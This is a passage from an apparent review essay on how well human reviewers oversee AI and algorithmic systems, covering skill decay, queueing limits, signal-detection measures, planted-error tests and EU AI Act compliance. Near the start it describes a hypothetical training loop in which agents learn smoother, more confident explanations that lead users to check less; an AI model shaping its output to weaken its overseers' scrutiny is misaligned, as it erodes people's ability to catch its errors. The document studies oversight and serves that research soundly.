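Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who leaves more to an agent gets less practice in the judgement she needs to catch its mistakes. They cite experienced software developers who trust an agent's plan to match what it will do and assume that code is correct because it has passed its tests.

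Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that the plants Bainbridge wrote about did not have. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings. If a tired user approves a step because the explanation reads well, that approval may count as a success in training. The next version then writes smoother and more confident explanations, and the user checks even less. Each part of this process is plausible, but they call it only a potential loop and do not report that anyone has observed all of it.

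Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise while its plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to get used to them. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because users need the same fading skills to evaluate explanations, and explanations can mislead.

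The argument that skills decline is less convincing when applied to oversight itself. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model, but those people were writing, not checking. A reviewer who reads a file, reaches a view and then compares it with the machine's answer uses her judgement on every case. Mitchell and colleagues' own remedies rely on this, as they suggest that users record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation and regularly do the underlying task without AI. Passive approval is therefore the likely cause of any decline, and records of use are needed to show how far skills decline in real workplaces.

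### Review as cover for flawed systems

If reviewers are as ineffective as these arguments suggest, requiring them might do more harm than good, because it would reassure people about a system that nobody is really checking. Green (2021) makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about each individual output. He argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot judge outputs reliably, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look legitimate.

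One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it may only support decisions judges would have made anyway. To improve decisions, it has to change some of them, and in those cases the court can't offer the reassurance that the sentence would have been the same without it.

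Rules that require human review can also shift blame from an agency to its frontline workers. An agency can praise its software as objective and precise, then respond to complaints by describing it as only a second opinion that a human reviews. Green says Austria's public employment service has defended its algorithm in both ways. If the software does harm, the worker who signed the decision takes the blame, although she did not choose the software or decide how the agency would use it.

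Green wants institutions to be mainly responsible for oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human review it proposes works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, he argues, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

That is right about a generally bad algorithm, but even a good one sometimes needs to be overridden. A very accurate risk score will still be wrong for a family whose records were mixed up with another's, and no public hearing before the software was installed could have caught that. Green's evidence is also less one-sided than his conclusion. He mentions an evaluation of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of its errors.

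His institutional check also has limits. Members of the public may lack the time or expertise to judge a technical report, and an agency often does not know which past outputs were wrong, so it may struggle to produce the evidence he demands. Even so, he is right to require the agency to prove that review works before relying on it, and his proposal still allows review that does.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

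To show that review works, an agency needs to know what effective review requires. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions. The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it. She needs self-control, so that she can choose an action and carry it out. She also needs fitting intentions, which means she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

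These conditions cover very different failures. An overseer whose stop button is disconnected lacks causal power. A racist who oversees university admissions software may have all the power and knowledge he needs, but he lacks fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues also imagine someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. They count this as a lack of self-control, although the fault lies with the job.

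Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make the overseer morally responsible for reducing the risk. On this account, a reviewer whose manager gives her too little time to learn what is in a file lacks epistemic access to it, so she is not morally responsible for the error she missed. The account therefore supports Green's complaint about blaming frontline staff, even though Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight than he is. They describe the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which people did find a system's errors.

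The main weakness of the account is that Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool have different requirements. That is reasonable for a definition, but it gives little help to an inspector who has to decide whether a particular office passes.

The conditions are also easier to meet for one case than for a whole day's work. The nurse who signed 200 triage categories in an hour could have checked any one of them properly, but not all 200. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the obstacles to oversight, but their definition does not cover how many cases one person can handle.

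### How many machines one person can supervise

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used the term "fan-out" for a similar limit, the number of robots that one person can control at once. In the simplest case, it depends on how long a robot can work alone and how long it then needs the operator's attention. If each robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the operator can keep ten running.

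The operator could manage at most ten robots, even if they took turns perfectly. Real machines often need help at the same time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two coding agents that need input from the same person at once, one of them because it does not know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report. The paper models a person who can answer at most one question per period. In this model, an agent that has done all it can alone should decide whether to search again or ask based on how many of its searches have failed.

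This helps only when the agent detects that it needs help. A machine that goes wrong without asking for help takes none of the operator's time, which makes the fan-out look higher. An office could report that one person oversees fifty agents only because she rarely looks at them. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that a supervisor with hundreds of agents cannot follow each one closely, so her job becomes choosing which ones to examine.

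*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews research on people who supervise several objects or work remotely. It reports that the time available to intervene is among the strongest predictors of how well they take over, and often matters more than experience alone. An operator supervising ten robots with no spare time may therefore do worse in an emergency than a less experienced colleague supervising five.

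### Queues

Reviewers often do not have to deal with two cases at once, because one of them can wait. But waiting times grow sharply as a reviewer's day fills up. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for queues in which work arrives at random:

average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average time per case

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time that the work takes up, and v measures how much the time per case varies. If every case takes equally long, v is 0.

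Suppose that cases take five minutes on average and v is 1. When the work fills half of the reviewer's time, a case waits an average of five minutes before she starts it. The wait is 20 minutes at 80 percent, 45 at 90 percent and 95 at 95 percent, and at 100 percent the queue grows without limit. If a reviewer is idle for a tenth of the day, a manager who fills half of that time with more cases would more than double the wait.

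Variation between cases matters because one very long case delays everything behind it, so AI assistance can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour on average by hand and 51 minutes with AI, including later repairs. Most tasks done with AI take only half an hour, but a few contain errors that are missed at first and need long repairs later. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the wait is almost five hours by hand and just over three with AI, because the saving in average time now matters more than the occasional long repair. These figures are invented, and the model treats a whole team as a single worker.

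### When a check pays

A reviewer with a growing queue can shorten it by checking less. Whether that makes her complacent depends on whether the checks she skips are worth making. In the simplest case, a check is worth making when the expected loss it prevents outweighs the time and effort it takes. That expected loss is the probability of an error, multiplied by the chance that the check will catch it and by the loss that catching it would avoid.

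Suppose an error would take ten hours (600 minutes) to fix later, and a five-minute check catches 90 percent of errors. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 600 × 0.9 = 10.8 minutes per output, so it is worth making. If 0.5 percent are wrong, it saves only 2.7 minutes, less than the five it takes, so a reviewer who skips it is not being complacent.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends this reasoning to a worker who can choose how long to check. In his example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten to repair it, and 600 to deal with it later if nobody finds it. Checking takes more time than it saves if fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts are wrong. Above that level, a sensible worker responds to a better machine by checking less, so the work gets faster, but about 0.85 percent of drafts still go out with an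 error in them.

The rule depends on the machine's error rate, which the reviewer may not know. If she believes the rate is a tenth of its true value, then in Lijo's example she can save about 12 minutes of work per task but cause a net loss of about 33 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 0.85 percent, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Lijo is an independent researcher who has tested parts of his model only on AI reviewers. Some of the exact results change if errors are found at a different rate, but the warning about over-trust holds no matter how the chance of finding an error grows with time.

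People already seem to apply a rough version of the rule. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked AI more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. They also said it depended on how interesting they found the task, which is not part of the rule.

When cases are waiting in a queue, each minute spent on one delays all the others. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who takes this into account will examine only the riskier outputs. In one of their illustrations, a reviewer checks every draft with more than about an 11 percent chance of error, but when risky drafts become more common, she checks only those above 33 percent. She applies this looser standard even though she is not biased, lazy or tired. This is a problem for Sterz and colleagues' account, since a person with good intentions and full authority can still let errors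 through because checking more drafts would delay the other cases too much.

The person who skips a check may also not be the one harmed by the error. When a caseworker wrongly accepts a low score, she saves five minutes and the harm falls on a child. If she considers only her own time and trouble, she will check less than this rule calls for.

### A reviewer with 400 minutes

A hypothetical example shows how load affects the share of errors a reviewer catches. The reviewer has 400 minutes in a day. A careful check takes five minutes and catches 90 percent of errors, while a skim takes 20 seconds and catches 20 percent.

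With 50 cases, she can check each one carefully in 250 minutes, catch 90 percent of the errors and have time to spare. With 500 cases, careful checks would take 2,500 minutes, more than six times the time she has. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the general condition that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer's available time. Otherwise, some outputs get no review or all of them get a less careful one.

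Her best plan is to examine 50 cases carefully in 250 minutes and skim the other 450 in the remaining 150. If she picks the 50 at random, they contain a tenth of the errors, and she catches 90 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Her overall catch rate is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20 = 27 percent. If 4 percent of the outputs are wrong, she catches between five and six of the 20 errors on an average day.

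Skimming is sensible when a reviewer has more cases than she can examine fully. If she spent a full five minutes on every case she opened, she would finish 80 and never see the other 420, and her catch rate would fall to about 14 percent.

The reviewer's workload may still be too high. If an error leads to 600 minutes of lost time, giving a random case a careful check instead of a skim saves about 17 minutes on average and takes less than five. The office would therefore save time overall by hiring more reviewers to do the checks she skips. But it may see no reason to hire them, because she clears all 500 cases every day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and notes that it can exist unnoticed long before any particular failure.

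A warning signal can help her choose which cases to check carefully. If the signal puts half of the errors among the 50, she catches 90 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. In total, she catches 11 of the 20 errors, or 55 percent, which is about twice as many as before, with no extra time. Sterz and colleagues describe one way to produce such a signal. The machine proposes a set of answers that is very likely to include the right one. If the set has only one answer, that answer goes through automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses.

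Such a signal helps only if the machine reports lower confidence when it is wrong. If it reports high confidence in nearly all of its mistakes, the 50 cases it flags might include only one of the 20 errors. The reviewer would then catch about 24 percent of the errors, fewer than if she had ignored the signal and picked 50 cases at random.

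## How the quality of oversight is measured

An office has to decide what good oversight would achieve before it can tell whether its reviewers do any good. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider oversight effective if it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe.

Human oversight can take three forms, from the least to the most demanding. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. In error detection, the person finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the machine together do better than either would alone.

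Handovers, error detection, and synergy each need their own test. For a handover, a tester can measure how long an operator takes to regain control and how well she then runs the process. For error detection, the tester can count the errors a reviewer catches. Testing for synergy requires results on the same kind of case from the machine alone, the person alone, and the two together. An office whose reviewers always see the machine's answer has no results for the person alone, so it cannot claim synergy.

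A count of caught errors measures harm only indirectly. A caseworker might catch 20 wrong risk scores that would each have led to a needless phone call, but miss the one that leaves a child in danger.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's job as signal detection. The basic measures are the hit rate H, which is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects.

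Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. She overrides 20 of the wrong outputs and 40 of the correct ones. Her hit rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40 percent, and her false-alarm rate is 40 ÷ 950, or 4.2 percent.

Two further measures combine these rates:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84 percent lies below +1 standard deviation, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

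The theory assumes that each output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Her impressions of the right outputs form one bell curve, and her impressions of the wrong ones form another, further towards the suspicious end. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, so it measures how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. If d′ is 0, she cannot tell them apart. She rejects every output that seems more suspicious than some threshold, and the criterion (c) is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the two peaks. A positive c means that she is reluctant to reject.

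In the example, z(40%) is −0.253 and z(4.2%) is −1.727, so d′ is about 1.47 and c is about 0.99. The reviewer has some ability to spot errors, but she needs strong grounds before she will override.

Whether her work helps depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If each output is a yes or a no, an override reverses it. She corrects 20 outputs and spoils 40, so accuracy falls from 95 percent to 93 percent. If accuracy were all that mattered, the office would do better without her. But if a missed error does five times as much harm as a wrong override, the 50 errors would do 250 units of harm without review. With review, the 30 missed errors would do 150 units and the 40 wrong overrides would do 40, for a total of 190. Leaving aside her wages, her review is worthwhile here whenever a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a wrong override.

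The costs also determine how readily she should reject. If a missed error cost 20 times as much as a wrong override, her best criterion would be close to 0. With the same sensitivity, she would then reject about 39 of the wrong outputs and 229 of the right ones. Accuracy would drop to 76 percent, but the total cost would be 449 units, compared with 640 at her present criterion. A manager who scored her on accuracy would be pushing her the wrong way. (This calculation assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which may not be true of real cases.)

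### What a single score hides

A reviewer's threshold can shift while her accuracy stays about the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants worked without AI, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and others could use AI to explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

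Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they reported a theme. Their criterion, the amount of evidence they required, was 0.19 lower than that of people without AI, or 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those without AI. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no different.

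This experiment shows that two groups can have similar accuracy but make different kinds of error. In the forensic work that inspired the task, a lower threshold would mean more false accusations. A "hit" meant finding a theme that was really there, so the results do not show how well people caught the AI's mistakes.

A hit rate by itself can be even more misleading. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. Together, the models caught more than 99 percent of the errors. But one of them also rejected 58 percent of the correct recommendations, and this rose to 96 percent as the recommendations came with more detailed accounts of how the assistant had checked its work. People may not react to such accounts in the same way, but a person who rejects nearly everything will also catch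 nearly every error.

Chen and colleagues also recorded whether each rejection named the requirement that the recommendation broke, and 98 percent of the correct rejections did. A test of human reviewers could include the same check, because a caseworker may reject a faulty score for the wrong reason and be right only by luck.

A tester may need to correct H and F before using the formulas. If a reviewer catches all 20 errors in a test, z(100%) is infinite and so is her sensitivity. The usual correction, which Chen and colleagues apply, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and one case to each total. Her hit rate becomes 20.5 ÷ 21, or 97.6 percent.

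Even an accurate hit rate does not explain why a reviewer missed the other errors. Gaube and colleagues list three things she needs to catch an error: the relevant information must be available, she must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. Suppose a caseworker does not realize that the software based a risk score on another family's records. The screen may not have shown dates of birth, she may not have looked at them, or she may have seen two different dates and taken one for a typing error. Better training might help with the third problem but would not fix the first.

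Signal detection suits reviewers better than operators, because a reviewer's work comes in separate cases. An operator who watches a chemical plant for eight hours and intervenes twice without need has two false alarms, but no obvious number of cases to divide them by. If the tester splits the shift into half-hour periods, the false-alarm rate is 2 out of 16, or 12.5 percent. With one-minute periods, it is 2 out of 480, or 0.4 percent. The operator's calculated sensitivity would therefore depend partly on the tester's choice of period. It is often more useful to report how many faults the operator caught, how quickly, and how many needless interventions they made per shift.

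### Measuring appropriate reliance

The simplest measures of appropriate reliance use the same counts. The reviewer of 1,000 outputs accepts 95.8 percent of the right ones and rejects 40 percent of the wrong ones. An office should keep these two figures separate. Overall, she judges 93 percent of the outputs correctly, but that figure is high mostly because right outputs are so common. Someone who accepted everything without looking would be correct 95 percent of the time.

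In a better test, the reviewer records her own answer before she sees the machine's. The tester then looks at the cases where the two answers differed and one was right. Suppose that in 100 of these cases the reviewer was wrong at first and the machine was right, and she switched to its answer in 70, so she accepted good advice 70 percent of the time. In another 40 cases she was right and the machine was wrong, and she kept her answer in 10, so she resisted bad advice only 25 percent of the time.

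These figures distinguish two problems that can produce the same low hit rate. This reviewer could often find the right answer by herself but gave it up when the machine disagreed. Another reviewer might never have known the right answer, and telling her to trust herself more would not help.

The test takes longer, and reviewers who have committed to an answer may defend it more firmly than they otherwise would. The result may therefore not apply to an office where reviewers see the machine's answer first. The test also leaves out cases where the reviewer and the machine made the same mistake, which may be the most dangerous.

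### Agreement, overrides and time

Most offices can easily measure how often reviewers agree with the machine, how often they override it and how long they spend on each case. None of these figures alone shows the quality of review.

The reviewer in the example agrees with the machine 94 percent of the time and overrides it 6 percent. A colleague who picked 60 of the 1,000 outputs at random and rejected them would have the same figures. On average, the colleague would reject 3 wrong outputs and 57 right ones, and accuracy would fall to 89.6 percent. Override records would not distinguish the two reviewers unless someone checked which overrides were correct.

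A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 6 percent to 2 percent after a software update, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking the outputs. Setting a target makes the rate even less informative, because reviewers who have to override 5 percent of outputs can do so whether or not those outputs are wrong.

Time per case is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short. Someone who approves a 300-page file after 20 seconds has not read it. Among longer reviews, more time does not necessarily mean better decisions. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who were given only a recommendation, but they were not significantly more accurate. A long recorded time may also include breaks.

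The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *TechDispatch #2/2025*. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a driving offence. A single minimum time for both tasks would be too long for the first or too short for the second.

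### When the right answer is late or unknown

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In some fields this eventually becomes clear, as when a lender learns whether a borrower repaid and can then score the decision to approve the loan. By then the software may have changed, so the score may describe an older version.

The lender will also never learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so its repayment figures cannot show when reviewers reject good applicants. And a single outcome cannot show that a risk score was wrong. If the software gives a family a 10 percent risk and a child is later harmed, the score may still have been right, since harm should occur in one in ten such families.

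When the correct answer will not be known in time, the office can ask experts to examine a sample of past cases. They should not see the machine's output or the reviewer's decision, because they might defer to either. The sample has to include outputs the reviewer accepted, since an audit of overrides alone would show how many were justified but not reveal the machine errors she accepted.

Such an audit needs to be large. Suppose experts check all 60 overrides from the example and a random 100 of the 940 accepted outputs. They would expect to find about three missed errors in the sample, which suggests about 28 among all 940, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 80. Her hit rate could therefore be from about 20 to 77 percent. The office would know that most accepted outputs were right, but it would know very little about how well she catches errors.

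Experts may never agree on the right answer to a question of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss hiring software that considers ten women and ten men and invites three women and four men to interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which counts as a sign of unfairness under the software provider's standard. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the person overseeing the software may reasonably think the result is fair. If she accepts it, an auditor cannot simply record that she missed an error. Showing that automation bias swayed her is also hard, because that requires some idea of what she should have decided.

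### Planted errors

A tester who doesn't have the correct answers can plant errors instead. The best-established example comes from airport security, where real bombs and guns are too rare for an airport to measure how well its staff detect them. Threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener spots it and gives her feedback.

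Threat image projection has three purposes, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* It makes threats more common so that screeners are more likely to find them, gives screeners feedback that they would otherwise almost never get, and measures their performance. At many airports, under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

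At the European airport where Riz à Porta and colleagues collected their images, screeners caught 88 percent of the projected threats. They probably catch a smaller share of real ones. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and judged 34 percent unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse.

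The problem was concentrated in trays of loose items such as shoes and jackets, where 65 percent of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8 percent for bags. The raters knew that each image contained a fake threat and could display a frame around the threat. They may have noticed flaws that a screener at work would miss, so the one-third figure does not measure how many fakes screeners recognise on the job.

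Unrealistic images matter less when an airport compares screeners with one another. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that people who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. An airport can therefore use projected threats to find its weaker screeners, but it should not assume that its screeners would catch 88 percent of real bombs.

Riz à Porta and colleagues advise keeping some fakes in trays, because the remedy of putting them only in bags might lead screeners to pay less attention to trays. Similarly, if a tester plants errors only in long, complicated case files because they are easier to hide there, reviewers may learn to skim the short ones.

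Another remedy is to build complete fake images in advance and check their quality. This works only where the screener cannot see the actual bag and notice that it doesn't match. Many reviewers of case files never meet the people concerned, so they couldn't notice such a mismatch either. Faking a plausible file may still be hard. A risk score of 18 for a family with no recorded problems is easy to plant but also easy to spot, whereas the software's own errors may look reasonable.

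The number of planted errors also matters, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Planting many errors can therefore make reviewers look better than they are when nobody is testing them. If the software makes 2 mistakes in 1,000 outputs and a tester adds 20, errors become eleven times as common. Airport security makes targets more common partly to keep screeners alert, but doing so in a test of ordinary performance distorts the result.

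Planting only a few errors in a reviewer's work gives an imprecise estimate of the share she catches. If she catches 8 of 20, her hit rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 19 to 64 percent. If she catches 40 of 100, the interval narrows to between about 30 and 50 percent. At two planted errors a week, it would take her about a year to see 100. An office can reach 100 in five weeks by pooling the results of ten reviewers, but the pooled rate measures the office as a whole and gives very little information about any one reviewer.

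Planted errors measure how often a reviewer catches mistakes, but not how often the reviewer rejects correct outputs. An airport screener who sent every bag for a search would catch every weapon image inserted into the X-rays, but would also flag every harmless bag. To calculate the false-alarm rate, the tester needs a set of outputs known to be correct, or at least an expert check of some of the outputs the reviewer rejected.

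Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that someone had made to fail on purpose. The warning applies most strongly when people cannot tell planted failures from real ones. In threat image projection, the screener gets feedback on the fake threats, so she need not blame the X-ray machine for them. An office could likewise tell reviewers that it plants errors and reveal each one right after the decision. Reviewers who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, so the result will slightly overstate their normal performance. That bias seems acceptable, because a reviewer who discovers a secret test may distrust both the software and her manager.

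The tester also has to stop a planted error from doing harm. A fake gun in an X-ray image hurts nobody if the screener misses it, but a fake diagnosis could reach a patient. If an approval takes effect at once, invented cases are safer than altered real ones.

### Spotting an error and acting on it

A reviewer may notice that an output looks wrong and still let it through. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured these two steps separately for reviews of teaching videos. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan. The participants first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

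The researchers altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. The researchers then discarded the errors that the experts could not fairly have been expected to spot, which left 26.

The experts caught 44 percent of these errors, meaning they gave the altered score an agreement rating of 1 or 2. They gave equally low ratings to 10 percent of the scores that were about right. By the formulas above, this is a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, so the experts could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent but tended not to object. The hit rate rose with the size of the error, from 29 percent for scores that were two points off to 41 percent for three points and 55 percent for four.

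These rates depend on where the researchers drew the line between agreeing and disagreeing. Dong and colleagues also report a measure that doesn't depend on that line, called the area under the curve. It is the chance that the experts agreed less with a randomly chosen planted error than with a randomly chosen correct score. Guessing would give 50 percent, and a perfect judge would reach 100 percent. The experts reached 77 percent.

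The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21 percent of them after seeing a planted error and 17 percent after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad output without revising their own rating.

This is less worrying than it sounds, because the experts had already scored the video, and one who spotted a bad AI score had no reason to revise her own. The dangerous response was to move towards the planted score, which happened in only about 17 percent of the revisions after planted errors, or roughly 11 of 312 ratings. In most offices, however, the machine's output stands unless the reviewer changes it, so an error she notices but leaves alone has the same effect as one she never saw. A test for such an office should count her final decisions, regardless of any doubts she reports.

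The study also shows how hard it is to establish the right answer. When the experts scored the videos without AI, they agreed only moderately, at 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher decided the correct scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, which may have favoured the AI. Asking more experts would not always have helped. One biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the AI flagged the mistake.

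The experts' scores moved closer to the researcher's after they saw the AI's unaltered output, with the average error falling from 0.87 to 0.73 points. When Dong and colleagues compared the scores with the experts' original consensus instead, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group scored the videos a second time without AI, so even this smaller improvement may be partly due to practice.

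### Testing whether oversight meets legal requirements

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but it does not specify how many errors they must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance.

An auditor with a checklist would ask whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has been trained, and whether anyone has told her about automation bias. This is quick and inexpensive, but a reviewer can learn about automation bias and still approve everything. The list also has no clear end, since an auditor could keep adding items, such as the overseer's skills, her hours or the length of her shifts.

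An empirical test would record whether people overseeing the system for a set time notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. It could also compare designs, such as different kinds of explanation. Such tests are expensive and need specialists. A result from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and it is unclear how often to repeat a test when the software or the staff change.

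Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. Testing only in those cases would miss some of the worst failures. A hospital where a nurse signs 200 triage categories in an hour could have a working override button, a training certificate and a clear written procedure, so it would pass the checklist and never be tested. It makes more sense to use checklists for what an auditor can confirm by looking, such as the button, and to require at least a small test with planted errors wherever the safety case depends on reviewers catching mistakes.

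Current proposals lean towards checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's duties into specific checks and sorts them into controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven checks for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that the system keeps logs in which any tampering would show. The checks for technical robustness, by contrast, include several tests, such as exposing the system to extreme loads and simulated attacks. The paper does not claim that its list is complete, but an auditor following it would not have to test whether the reviewer notices a wrong output.

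Official standards may eventually provide more detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply. Buscemi and colleagues described this work as still under way in December 2025. Langer and colleagues mention an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, which was at the committee-draft stage when they wrote. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that small firms without a compliance department would find the uncertainty especially hard to handle.

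Regulators' guidance is clearer about the aim of oversight than about how to measure it. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions, and effective if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. It adopts a slightly altered version of the four conditions proposed by Sterz and colleagues, and tells organisations to give reviewers enough time and ensure they can override the system without fearing the consequences. The EDPS states that its guidance does not offer a legal interpretation.

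The EDPS also recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions by itself. To apply this, an organisation has to decide what counts as heavy reliance. How often a reviewer accepts the system's output when it is wrong is a more useful measure than how often she agrees with it overall, because even a careful reviewer will agree in most cases with software that is right 95 percent of the time.

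## Experiments on people monitoring machines

Psychologists measured how often people watching radar screens, dials and simulated cockpits detected signals or faults, decades before researchers did the same for caseworkers reviewing algorithmic outputs. Their results are the main evidence for the weaknesses that Bainbridge saw in operators. In these experiments the researcher creates every fault and knows when it occurred, which is rarely possible in a real workplace. But many of the participants were students who had practised for a few minutes and faced no consequences for missing a fault.

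### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council review written with tank crews in mind, describes what he and later researchers found.

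In Mackworth's Clock Test, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps, and the participant watched for the occasional double step. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Watchers detect fewer signals over time, and they also raise fewer false alarms. In a substantial number of studies, their sensitivity hardly changed but their criterion rose, so they wanted stronger evidence before they reported anything. One possible reason is that people start out expecting more signals than they get, and adjust as they learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events.

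People also tend to detect a smaller share of signals when routine events come faster. Someone who inspects a flash of light every two seconds, looking for an occasional brighter one, will usually miss a larger share of the bright flashes than someone who inspects one every twelve seconds, even if bright flashes are equally common in both sequences. Irregular timing also makes detection worse, because the watcher cannot rest between events.

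The decline does not appear in every task. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, performance began to fall from the first signal. But Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although the participants missed many signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls this disagreement perplexing, and it is a good reason not to treat half an hour as a fixed limit on human attention.

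### Rare targets

People detect a larger share of signals when signals are common. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched cluttered pictures for tools, a task that resembles baggage screening. They missed about 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

In 2013 Wolfe and another group of colleagues found that newly trained American airport screeners, whose job is to find rare objects, also missed more targets when targets were rare. This confirms the direction of the effect in people with professional training, but the study did not test screeners with years of experience.

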